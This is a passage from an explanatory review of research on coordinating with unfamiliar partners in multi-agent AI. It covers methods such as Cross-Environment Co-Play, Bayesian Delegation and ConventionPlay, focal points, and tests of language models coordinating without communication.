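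An experiment could separate these explanations by training CEC agents only in tied layouts, with the squares and starting positions in many different places. If the agents still did well with strangers, unequal distances wouldn't be necessary, but if they did badly, many unusual situations wouldn't be enough.

### CEC in Overcooked

To test CEC on a larger task, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens. It works as follows:

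1. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts and removes everything else.
2. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter in places that a cook can reach, then adds a second set wherever there is room.
3. It places the two cooks. If a wall divides the kitchen, it puts one on each side.
4. It turns the kitchen by 90 degrees half of the time.
5. It rejects the kitchen and starts again if the objects are arranged as in one of the test layouts.

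The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens. Jha and colleagues trained CEC agents for 3 billion steps on randomly chosen kitchens, and trained the other methods for just as long on one standard layout at a time. They ran six seeds per method.

Another method was E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training), which the paper describes as the best existing method for working with new partners in a familiar kitchen. An E3T agent practises with a copy of itself that makes some of its moves at random, about half in this experiment. An additional network learns to predict the partner's next move.

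In the five standard kitchens, CEC had a higher average cross-play score than self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, though it had never trained in them. In 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored 0. Jha and colleagues think that these agents had learned sequences of moves, such as walking to the third cell from the left, and not the structure of the task. Another 100 million steps of training in one standard kitchen raised CEC's cross-play score there but lowered it in new kitchens.

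In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise, with the upper cook doing more of the work, while another had learned to circle the other way, with the lower cook doing more. Their conventions clashed and they struggled together, but a CEC agent could work with either. The CEC agent also moved around more of the kitchen and used both pots, while each self-play agent seemed to use at most one.

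Kang and colleagues later retrained several of these methods with ten seeds each, and their results are less favourable to CEC. The scores below are for agents paired with partners from other runs of the same method.

| Layout | CEC | Fictitious Co-Play | E3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 219 | 227 | 165 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251 | 479 | 226 |
| Coordination Ring | 175 | 166 | 98 |
| Forced Coordination | 81 | 140 | 105 |
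| Counter Circuit | 52 | 107 | 38 |

CEC beat E3T in four of the five kitchens but lost to Fictitious Co-Play in four. So it is doubtful that varied environments generally prepare agents for new partners better than varied partners do, at least when the kitchen is known in advance. Fictitious Co-Play trained separately for each kitchen, while CEC used one agent for all of them.

Which method takes less time to train also depends on the number of kitchens. Kang and colleagues trained CEC in about 44 hours, while Fictitious Co-Play took just over three hours per kitchen on average. Fictitious Co-Play is therefore faster to train for five known kitchens, but CEC would be faster for more than about 14.

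Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step rounds with agents trained by different methods, in random order. CEC agents scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did. E3T agents scored highest, but unlike the CEC agents, they had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

People nevertheless preferred CEC. After each round they rated their partner on seven questions, and found CEC agents the most adaptable, most enjoyable and least frustrating. They rated the version with extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher overall than E3T. CEC agents bumped into people less often than any other agents did.

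Jha and colleagues think CEC agents score lower partly because they adapt to people who are playing badly, while E3T agents keep pursuing points. An agent that gets out of its partner's way avoids a clash but can leave work undone. Agents that learn to always wait for their partner have a similar problem.

### When varied layouts still leave conventions

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) shows that CEC doesn't always prevent arbitrary conventions. It uses a foraging task with two goals, in which two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers placed the goals at random in training and held out some positions for testing.

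All the methods did well with familiar partners in familiar layouts. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new positions. CEC agents handled new positions well with a familiar partner but did worse with a new partner. The researchers conclude that, in this task, varied environments alone do not stop self-play agents from forming conventions.

This result also counts against unequal distances as a full explanation for CEC's success. On the five-by-five board with the agents on opposite edges, 198 of the 253 placements (78%) have one goal where both agents can meet sooner, nearly as many as in the Dual Destination game. The incentive is somewhat weaker, since meeting at the slower goal takes 1.3 extra steps on average instead of 1.8, but that gap seems too small to explain such different results. Another difference is that the foraging study describes randomizing only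 the goals, while the Dual Destination experiment randomized the starting positions too, so its agents may have practised in a wider range of situations.

The researchers' remedy, *Cross-Environment Co-Play* (CECP), varies both partners and layouts. It trains several CEC agents separately and saves each at an early, middle and late stage. A new agent then practises with these saved partners in random layouts. In the notation above, CECP maximizes the average of S(πi, π, mi) over partners and layouts together. CECP scored about twice as high as CEC with new partners in new layouts of the foraging task.

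The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own action. That state also depends on the partner's move, so predicting it well requires some knowledge of how the partner behaves. Without this extra task, CECP did worse with new partners in Overcooked.

CEC agents also follow different conventions in Overcooked. In one Coordination Ring situation, a cook stands in the bottom left corner with an onion. Some CEC agents preferred to go up, starting a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to go right, starting an anticlockwise one. This is better evidence of a clash than different choices near a pot, because cooks circling in opposite directions block each other.

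The researchers also measured how differently the agents in each partner population behaved, using a score that is zero when all agents choose their actions with the same probabilities. The score averaged 0.299 for the CEC agents and 0.309 for the population used by Fictitious Co-Play across the five kitchens. Agents trained in random kitchens therefore differed about as much as agents trained repeatedly in one, though some of these differences may be harmless. The CEC agents did differ less in Coordination Ring, at 0.245 compared with 0.384.

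CECP beat CEC and five other methods on average in the standard kitchens, and it beat CEC in 100 new ones. In a study with 73 people, each participant played one 200-step round with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. One agent used CECP, and the others used CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, MEP and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study.

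The comparison with CEC is also unequal in computation. CECP trains six CEC partners for 3 billion steps each, then trains a new agent with them for another 3 billion. That makes 21 billion steps, compared with 3 billion for a single CEC agent. The experiments don't show how much a larger network or longer training would have helped CEC alone.

Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine varied partners with varied environments by training E3T agents in random kitchens, with a partner that made half of its moves at random. With new partners in the five standard kitchens, the combined method scored 28.2, compared with 130.5 for CEC. It did better in the 100 new kitchens, where it scored 58.1 and beat CEC agents that had received extra practice in a standard kitchen (41.7). It earned about half as much reward as CEC in the same training time. Jha and colleagues suggest that random partners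 and changing layouts together made learning too noisy, and that the method needed larger networks and longer training.

Several differences could explain CECP's success, including the prediction task, the extra computation and its partners' more consistent behavior. A partner that makes random moves is hard to predict but doesn't follow a different convention. A saved CEC agent that circles anticlockwise keeps doing so, which gives the new agent a convention to recognize.

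However, CECP again needs enough partners to cover the conventions. Suppose each partner is equally likely to follow any of a task's conventions. With two conventions, as in a choice between two goals, six partners include both 97% of the time. With 24 conventions, as when four agents divide four destinations, six partners include a given one only 23% of the time. Coverage would be better if the new agent only had to go to the destination the other three leave free, because six independent teams include one that leaves a given destination free 82% of the time. Varied layouts could reduce the number of conventions that survive training, but nobody has measured by how much.

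## Reading and steering the partner during the task

Practising with a population prepares an agent for a stranger only if the population included the stranger's convention or a similar one. An agent that works out the convention from the stranger's own moves doesn't depend on this, because each move can rule out a large fraction of the possible conventions. When two agents split ten destinations equally, the partner may have learned to take any of 252 sets of five. Its first choice of destination leaves 126 possible sets, and its next four choices leave 56, 21, 6 and 1.

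### Six divisions and four corridors

Suppose red and blue start in a hall with corridors leading north, east, south and west. A destination lies five steps down each corridor, and the team finishes once they have visited all four between them. Blue has learned to visit two of the destinations, in either order, and leave the other two to red. Red doesn't know which two blue will visit, so it starts by giving each of the six possible divisions the same probability.

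Blue goes north, comes back and then goes east. The table shows how red's beliefs change. The first figure in each pair is based on the assumption that blue never makes a mistake. The second is based on the assumption that blue goes to an unvisited destination in its own share nine times in ten, and to one of the other unvisited destinations otherwise.

| Blue's share | Red's share | At the start | After blue goes north | After blue then goes east |
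|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, east | South, west | 17% | 33% / 30% | 100% / 81% |
| North, south | East, west | 17% | 33% / 30% | 0% / 4.5% |
| North, west | East, south | 17% | 33% / 30% | 0% / 4.5% |
| East, south | North, west | 17% | 0% / 3.3% | 0% / 4.5% |
| East, west | North, south | 17% | 0% / 3.3% | 0% / 4.5% |
| South, west | North, east | 17% | 0% / 3.3% | 0% / 1% |

These figures come from Bayes' rule. Red multiplies the probability of each division by the chance that blue would make the observed move under that division, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. For the 81% figure, red multiplies 0.30 by 0.9 to get 0.27. The products for all six divisions add up to 0.333, and 0.27/0.333 is 0.81.

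Learning the division by watching blue takes time. If red knew the division from the start, the team would finish in 15 steps (five out, five back and five out again). If red waits until it is certain, it waits until step 11, when it sees blue enter the second corridor. It then needs 15 more steps, so the team finishes at step 26.

Red can do better by watching blue for one step and then guessing. Once blue has set off north, red picks one of the other three corridors. Two times in three, blue wasn't going to visit that corridor, and the team finishes at step 16. Otherwise blue wastes its second trip, red has to make three trips, and the team finishes at step 26, which is no later than if red had waited. On average, the team finishes in 19.3 steps. If blue also skipped any destination that red had already visited, the team would always finish at step 16.

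With ten destinations, red's first guess falls within blue's share 4/9 of the time instead of 1/3. The number of possible shares grows from 6 to 252, but red's next choice is only a little harder, because red doesn't need to know the whole division to make a useful move.

The number of options can matter even less when both agents watch each other and can keep trying. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, study two players who must pick the same one of m identical options and who see each other's picks after every round. Their *wait-or-move* rule would also suit the card game used to test MATE: both players first pick at random, and after a miss each tosses a coin every round between the two options first picked. The first round succeeds with probability 1/m, and after a miss they need two more rounds on average, so the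 expected total is

1 + 2(1 − 1/m) = 3 − 2/m.

The rule takes an average of 2 rounds for two options, 2.8 for ten and just under 3 for a million. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no other rule is as fast on average when there are six or more options. They also show that a version of the rule takes an average of at most 3 − 2p rounds in any two-player win-or-lose game of this kind, where p is the chance that random first picks succeed. For two agents that must choose different destinations out of ten, p is 0.9 and the limit is 1.2 rounds.

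### Bayesian Delegation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, applied the same kind of inference to cooking tasks. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, keeps a probability for every way of assigning agents to subtasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting lettuce on a plate. Two agents may share a subtask, so two agents and two subtasks give four assignments. Each agent does the following:

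1. It gives more weight at the start to assignments that the team could finish quickly, and none to those that include a subtask that isn't yet possible.
2. After every step, it multiplies the probability of each assignment by how well everyone's moves fit it. A move fits in proportion to e^(βQ), where Q is the future reward that the agent could expect from the move if it were working on that subtask. With β = 0, the method treats everyone as moving at random, and with a very large β it assumes that nobody makes mistakes.
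3. It takes the most probable assignment and plans its own part. If the assignment gives two agents the same subtask, it plans for both and carries out its own half.

Each agent bases its beliefs only on moves that everyone can see, and ignores what it privately intended. Both agents therefore reason from the same evidence, which helps them settle on the same assignment without exchanging messages.

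Wang, Wu and colleagues tested teams of identical agents on nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. These are the average numbers of steps to finish:

| Method | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Equal starting beliefs, then updated | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Agents never share a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
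| Each agent does whatever it can finish soonest | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, the starting beliefs mattered more than learning about the partner. Compared with agents that had both, agents that never learned took only 2.3 more steps, while agents that learned but started from equal beliefs took 15 more. The starting beliefs favour quick assignments, so agents that share them often choose the same division. Learning helped more with three agents, and also in a salad task that neither of two agents could finish alone. The ingredients can be combined in three orders, and agents that didn't learn couldn't recover if they began with different ones.

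When Wang, Wu and colleagues paired each kind of agent with all the others, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and the version that never updates averaged 50.0, so the advantage with unfamiliar partners was small. Forty-five people also watched short scenes of two agents cooking and rated what each was trying to do. Their ratings were closer to the probabilities from Bayesian Delegation than to those from the alternatives.

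This method needs no practice partners, but it still has to consider the possible assignments of agents to subtasks. If every agent can take any of s subtasks, n agents have sⁿ assignments. Three agents and five subtasks have 125, and ten agents and ten subtasks have ten billion. Wang, Wu and colleagues expect larger groups to need norms, hierarchies or conventions as well.

### Learning over several rounds

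Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, the Coordination Transformer (*CooT*), to go directly from observing a partner to responding. They first trained partners with hidden preferences, such as a cook who avoids picking up dishes, and a best-response agent for each. From recordings of 36 such pairs, the network learned to predict the best-response agent's next action, given some earlier rounds with the same partner. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it adapts only because its input includes the last five rounds.

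In tests in five Overcooked kitchens, CooT played 50 rounds in a row with each new partner. It averaged 68.8 points, compared with 56.2 for HSP, which trains one agent with partners that have hidden preferences. Its lead over HSP was largest in a kitchen called Bothway Coordination (101.9 against 55.0), but an agent that simply imitated the recorded best responses scored 99.0 there. In a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes, CooT scored 46.0 and HSP 29.4, while in the ordinary version HSP scored slightly higher. CooT kept improving for about 15 rounds. When the partner suddenly changed to one with different preferences, CooT recovered within one to six rounds.

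Each of 36 people also played eight rounds in a row with CooT and with each of three other agents. Teams with CooT scored 63.5 on average, compared with 53.0 for teams with the next best agent, and half the participants chose CooT as their favourite partner.

These results are about partners who meet repeatedly. CooT has no earlier rounds to learn from at a first meeting, when a clash of conventions does the most harm. Wang, Chuang and colleagues also found that performance fell when CooT had more than five rounds of history, and they attribute the drop to outdated information.

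### When both agents adapt

In the four-corridor example, red benefits from waiting a step because blue goes ahead regardless. If blue had also learned to wait, both would stand in the hall.

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must make the same recipe, out of three, without communicating. Agents that practised with fixed partners learned to wait until the partner had shown its choice, and committed second in 85.5% of rounds. Five existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but only 35% to 56% of the time with partners that also adapt.

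Switching too readily causes a different failure. Kuusisto and Rönnholm give the example of two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. They note that their wait-or-move rule could fail this way if two computers used the same random number generator, because both would switch in the same rounds forever.

A simple model covers both failures. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a person's *adaptability* as the probability of switching to the robot's plan when the two disagree. Suppose both agents can switch, with probabilities a and b. They agree on the next step if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

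a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

This is zero if both always insist (a = b = 0) or both always give way (a = b = 1), and 1 if one always insists and the other always gives way. A leader and a follower can therefore agree faster than two equally flexible agents, but they have to settle who leads.

Language models have both problems too. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seated five copies of a model around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both neighbouring forks to eat, so if everyone takes the fork on the left at once, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously, the share of runs ending in deadlock ranged from 25% (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. Taking turns fixed this for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still got stuck in 60% of runs because its agents waited too often.

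Hasan and BusiReddyGari eliminated deadlock among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents either by letting them exchange three rounds of messages before acting or by giving them a rule that made neighbours start with different hands. A single round of messages hardly helped. Agents that announce their plans simultaneously can announce conflicting plans, and they then need another round to resolve the conflict.

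Biswas and colleagues address this by training agents in levels. Level 0 consists of hand-designed agents that each follow one recipe. Level 1 trains with level 0 and learns to wait. Level 2 trains with level 1, whose agents seldom move first, so it learns to lead. Level 2 committed first in 79.6% of rounds. Its success rate with new level 1 partners was 82%, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with fixed partners. All five existing methods also improved when the researchers trained them this way. In a study with 25 people, level 2 agents completed the dish in 79.6% of rounds, compared with 52.0% for PACE.

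Leading is harder when the partner may be unable to follow, because an agent that sticks to its choice could wait forever. When Biswas and colleagues used partners that could make only some of the recipes, level 2 agents learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the partner. Partners that could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, versus 29 for those that couldn't. When the partner couldn't use the ingredient, the agent changed recipe 61% of the time. Only 21% of the rounds in which it changed succeeded, but none succeeded when it didn't change.

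### ConventionPlay

The conventions discussed so far have been equally good. When they are not, a leader should also consider which one it steers its partner toward, because the partner may be following a poor convention when it could follow a better one. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot that makes an opening move to find out how adaptable a person is before deciding whether to lead or follow. ConventionPlay, a training method from Sriraman and colleagues, teaches agents to do something similar with partners that can follow only some conventions.

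It has three levels of agent:

- **Level 0** agents come from separate self-play runs, and each follows one convention. The method groups them into conventions by their cross-play scores.
- **Level 1** agents can adapt, but only within limits. Each trains with level 0 partners from at least two of the conventions, but never from all of them.
- **Level 2** is the finished agent. It trains with partners from both lower levels and isn't told which kind it has met.

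An agent trained only with level 0 partners learns to follow them, since they can't change. A level 2 agent can sometimes earn more by trying a better convention, but some partners can't follow, so it has to test what each one can do.

Sriraman and colleagues used three two-player tasks. In a repeated matching game, the players choose among eight actions in each of 20 trials and score when they match. In a meeting task, they must go to the same one of six landmarks, and each player sees the partner's velocity but not the partner's position. In the third, Task-Relay, the players work in a small factory and build one object by one of five methods, such as welding or riveting. Only the player holding the object can work on it, and changing tools takes time, so the other should prepare the next tool meanwhile.

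Each task had a version in which all conventions gave the same reward, one in which some gave more, and one in which every convention gave a different reward. The table shows scores for the last version, with Fictitious Co-Play first and ConventionPlay second. The maximum score is 100, which many of the partners can't reach with anyone.

| Task | Partners fixed on one convention | Trained partners that adapt | Hand-written partners that adapt |
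|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 37.4 / 36.6 | 24.0 / 52.6 | 14.9 / 17.2 |
| Meeting | 56.5 / 60.6 | 53.7 / 66.1 | 27.9 / 36.6 |
| Task-Relay | 38.9 / 44.7 | 14.5 / 53.7 | 24.8 / 58.6 |

The largest gap is in Task-Relay with trained partners that adapt, where ConventionPlay scored about 54 and Fictitious Co-Play about 14. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the gap to players each repeating harmless actions while they wait for the other to commit. Training agents in levels was not enough by itself, since SyKLRBR also does this, but without limiting what the adaptive agents can do, and it scored only 2 or 3.

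The size of the gap is uncertain. Fictitious Co-Play's scores had a standard deviation of 24 across its five training runs, so one or two runs probably did much better than the rest. ConventionPlay scored only 32 with the other of its two ways of grouping conventions. When all five manufacturing methods gave the same reward, ConventionPlay and Fictitious Co-Play both scored about 83. Fictitious Co-Play agents can evidently get started with an adaptive partner in that case, so a tendency to wait doesn't fully explain why they fail when the rewards differ.

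Testing a partner takes time and can lower the score. With a partner fixed on the worst convention in the matching game, most other methods adopted that convention within one to three steps, while ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for three to six. Sriraman and colleagues report an overall loss of up to 5% with fixed partners when payoffs differ. Some gaps were larger. In the version of Task-Relay with unequal payoffs, ConventionPlay scored 74 with fixed partners, compared with 81 for the best alternative.

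The loss also looks small partly because most of the testing is with partners whose convention yields a low score. As a share of the best possible score with each partner, ConventionPlay scored 86% in the matching game and Fictitious Co-Play scored 95%.

A short calculation shows when testing is worthwhile. Suppose the pair can earn v points a step now, a better convention would earn V, and T steps remain. The agent tries the better convention for s steps, earning nothing, and the partner can follow with probability q. Testing pays on average if

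q > sv / ((T − s)(V − v)).

If 20 steps remain, the test takes three steps and the better convention is worth twice as much, q must be above 3/17, or about 18%, for the test to be worthwhile. If the better convention is worth only 10% more, no value of q is high enough. In a task with n! equally good divisions, an agent has no reason to steer its partner towards a particular one, though it may still need to go first to end a standoff.

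ConventionPlay has been tried only with five to eight conventions, and Sriraman and colleagues say that larger or overlapping sets remain an open problem. The number of possible partners grows faster than the number of conventions. With c conventions, a level 1 agent can have any of 2^c − c − 2 sets of abilities, which is 25 for five conventions, 246 for eight and almost 17 million for 24. Training may not need them all, since scores levelled off after a moderate number of level 1 partners. But the level 0 runs must first find the conventions, so the method has the same coverage problem as population training.

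Training in levels also leaves open who leads when two level 2 agents meet. Two agents that have both learned to lead could clash, just as two followers deadlock. The main tests of NestRL and ConventionPlay do not cover this case, because they pair the finished agent with lower-level partners, hand-written programs or people.

### When adaptation cannot help

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob. One kind of Bob cooperates as long as Alice always plays her first action, and another kind as long as she always plays her second. Either way, the pair earns 2 points a round. If Alice ever plays the wrong action, Bob switches permanently to a safe action that earns 1 point. Alice must choose her first action before she knows which kind of Bob she has met, so she can guarantee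 an average of only 3/2 points a round, however well she learns afterwards. With N kinds of Bob, each requiring a different action, the same reasoning gives 1 + 1/N. In this example, the number of conventions matters as much as it would for an agent that can't adapt.

Bayesian Delegation assumes that every agent can see the whole kitchen. In the example with four corridors, if red can't see blue, each of the six divisions keeps a probability of 1/6. Red can only visit the destinations one by one until the team has covered them all, which takes 28.3 steps on average and 35 at worst. Watching blue's first step cuts the average to 19.3.

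Steering a partner can fail when there is too little time. When Sriraman and colleagues made partners stop adapting after a few steps, ConventionPlay lost its advantage and did slightly worse than the best alternatives. A partner may also adapt so slowly that it seems not to adapt at all. Loftin and Oliehoek give the example of Bob, who responds to whichever action Alice has played most often so far. If she has played one action for 100 rounds, she must play another for more than 100 before he responds to it. If she gives up after 50, she will wrongly conclude that he can't adapt.

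They prove that this problem has no general solution. In a game where the players earn 1 point for matching on one of N options, for every learning method there is an adaptive partner with whom it scores close to ½((N − 2)/N)² points a round less than the best fixed choice. The shortfall is about 0.06 for three options and 0.32 for ten. This partner would cooperate if Alice committed permanently to the right option, but it keeps increasing how long she must stay with an option to find out whether it is the right one. The partner in the proof is designed to defeat one particular method, so the result doesn't show that ordinary partners are this difficult. But any guarantee has to assume something about how the partner adapts, as NestRL and ConventionPlay do by training against a chosen set of lower-level agents.

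## Cues that people and language models use to choose

Adapting to a partner takes time, but two strangers may not need to adapt if one option stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling described such options, now called *focal points*, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A bar or a library would have worked just as well, but the station was a traditional meeting place.

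### What a cue is worth

A cue helps most when there are many options. In another of Schelling's questions, two players won if both said "heads" or both said "tails". In one role 16 of 22 people said heads, and in the other 15 of 22 did. A random pair with one person from each role would match 58% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from tossing coins. Schelling also asked groups of three to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. There are six possible orders, so three players choosing at random would all agree one time in 36. But 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 people in the three roles wrote ABC, so a random group with one person from each role would all write it 55% of the time.

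To divide a task, agents need a cue that sends them to different places, such as "take the nearest" or a fixed ordering of agents and destinations. If they instead chose the destination that stands out to everyone, they would all go there.

However, every agent has to use the same cue. If each of ten agents independently uses it 95% of the time, and one exception is enough to make the division fail, the team succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10), compared with 0.04% for ten agents choosing at random.

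### Comparing people with language models

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared language models with about 50 people whom Bardsley and colleagues had tested in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's test had 14 multiple-choice questions, which people answered under three instructions: pick any answer, guess what another person would pick, or try to give the same answer as a partner.

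The *coordination index* is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If m_j of n participants chose answer j, the index is the sum of m_j(m_j − 1) over all answers, divided by n(n − 1). Multiplying by the number of possible answers gives a normalized index, which is about 1 for random choices. Suppose 30 of 50 people choose one of five answers and the rest split evenly among the other four. The index is then 0.39 and the normalized index is 1.9, so people agree nearly twice as often as they would by chance.

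The main comparison used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When the instruction was just to pick, the models agreed more than people did, because people's personal favourites varied. When the aim was to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose the central option.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled it. Asking the models for the option "most culturally relevant to humans" brought them up to or above the human level on both sets of questions.

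### Dividing discs

Aharon and colleagues also used a game that is closer to dividing destinations. Two players privately assign each disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, its owner earns its value; if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. With k discs, each player has 2^k possible assignments, so there are 4^k combinations, and the players agree completely in 2^k of them. (Aharon and colleagues give the total as 2^(k+1), which is right only for one disc.) Players choosing at random would agree on everything with probability 1/2^k, but players who both follow the rule "each disc goes to the nearest player" agree on every disc that isn't equally close to both.

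The researchers paired GPT-oss models with the recorded choices of 93 students. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a program that followed the nearest-player rule. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned as much for itself, about 28 points, but its human partners averaged 19 points instead of 32.

In this game the players' interests partly conflict because each would like more of the discs. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, tested whether cues fail because players want different outcomes or because one player earns more than the other. In their experiment, two people had to divide two discs without talking. The table shows the three main games, with payments of £8 and £13.

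| Game | First division pays | Second division pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | £8 and £8 | £8 and £8 |
| Pizza Night | £13 and £8 | £13 and £8 |
| Battle of the Sexes | £13 and £8 | £8 and £13 |

Earlier experiments had found that cues greatly improve coordination in the first game but work less well in the third. In some versions of the third game, people did worse than if they had chosen at random. The Pizza Night game has unequal payments, but neither player has a reason to prefer one division to the other. Isoni and colleagues found that people still used cues successfully when payments were unequal, and that the main barrier was conflict of interest. A team with one shared reward shouldn't face this barrier.

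Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate when they follow different cues. If half of all agents follow one cue and half follow another, two strangers who must choose the same option match only half the time. With ten options, that is better than the 10% they would get by choosing at random, but it still leaves the agents split between two incompatible conventions.

### Conventions that people teach each other

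People can also learn conventions in advance. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, from October 2026, measures how much Hanabi players rely on them. For every card played, a program uses the hints and the visible cards to calculate the probability that the play will fail. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. If the average probability is 41% and 1% of plays fail, the gap is 40 percentage points. A positive gap suggests that players read more into hints than their literal content, though a partner who chooses to hint about playable cards would also produce one.

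The study compares 425 human games with agents trained by *off-belief learning*, a method that produces agents in levels. Level 1 learns to take past actions literally, and each later level may read more into them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. It was 26.2 points in the human games and 27.6 in a second collection of 1,858 human games.

| Situation in which a card is played | Human share of plays | Human gap | Level 5 share of plays | Level 5 gap |
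|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint about it | 29.0% | 40.9 | 40.4% | 40.3 |
| Right after a number hint about it | 24.5% | 20.1 | 24.3% | 11.9 |
| Right after a colour hint about a different card | 2.6% | 61.3 | 0.3% | 13.7 |

The rule that a colour hint means "play this card" accounts for about three quarters of the level 5 gap. The last row shows where people differ most from the agents. In 193 cases, people played a card that no hint had touched right after a colour hint about another card. The literal risk averaged 70%, but only 6% of the plays failed. Players on the website that supplied the games publish and teach this convention, which they call the finesse. The result therefore shows how much a community can agree on beforehand, but it is weak evidence of what strangers would work out for themselves.

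A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 agents averaged 24.2 points, compared with 18.5 for people. Conventions can substitute for one another. Blocking each of eight kinds of play separately lowered the agents' scores by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered them by 1.84.

### Language models that meet as strangers

Language models share much of their training data, so they might use the same cues. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine small games and two kinds of agent. A *text agent* reads a description of the game and chooses its moves one at a time. A *code agent* reads the description once and writes a program that plays both roles.

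For code agents, self-play means running both halves of one program together. Cross-play combines half of one program with half of another, written either by the same model or by a different one. The prompts explained the test and told the models to aim for a high score with independently written partners. The code agents were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, and each wrote six programs per game. These are the average scores:

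| Game | Task | Own program | Same model, another program | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal which animal is present | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | Ten rounds of a similar game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| The same, permuted signals | The sender can't see which signal appears | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with one best code | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
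| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card, with two best codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that can't hold two for long | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | Pick a rewarded cell in a grid | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, ten rounds | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In Cat and Dog, Alice sees an animal and can turn on a light for Bob, who then guesses the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal and they finish with 5. Either player can also end the game for a point or less. The conventions "on means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well. If Bob is going to guess, the light is better than removing the wall only when he reads it correctly more than 75% of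 the time.

In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention because a light is a warning. Both arguments were reasonable, but they led to opposite codes.

The code agents had similar trouble with alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but some programs put "on" first, and others treated off and on as 0 and 1. The animals' order reverses in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

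Models also couldn't reliably predict their own choices. Text agents using GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that their partner was an identical copy. They behaved as if a copy would surely share their idea of what was natural, but their own choices weren't consistent enough to justify that assumption.

### Deciding who goes first

The navigation games most resemble dividing destinations, because the players have to take different roles. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents start at opposite ends of a five-tile tunnel and must swap places. The middle tile holds only one agent, so one must wait. If both try to enter at once, neither moves. Hayler and colleagues based the game on a video of two Waymo cars that kept yielding to each other.

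Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 5 points each when paired with copies of themselves, but an average of 68.3 when paired with other programs by the same model. One smooth crossing and two deadlocks of 100 steps would give this average. The sample is small, because six programs make only three separate pairs. Text agents, which can reconsider at every step, failed in at most 2% of rounds, but in this game the researchers tested them only with copies of themselves.

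In Brittle Bridge, both agents must cross a bridge that collapses if they stay on it together for more than one turn, which carries a 1,000-point penalty. Some programs written by Claude and DeepSeek broke the bridge even in self-play, so conflicting conventions aren't the main cause of the poor cross-play scores.

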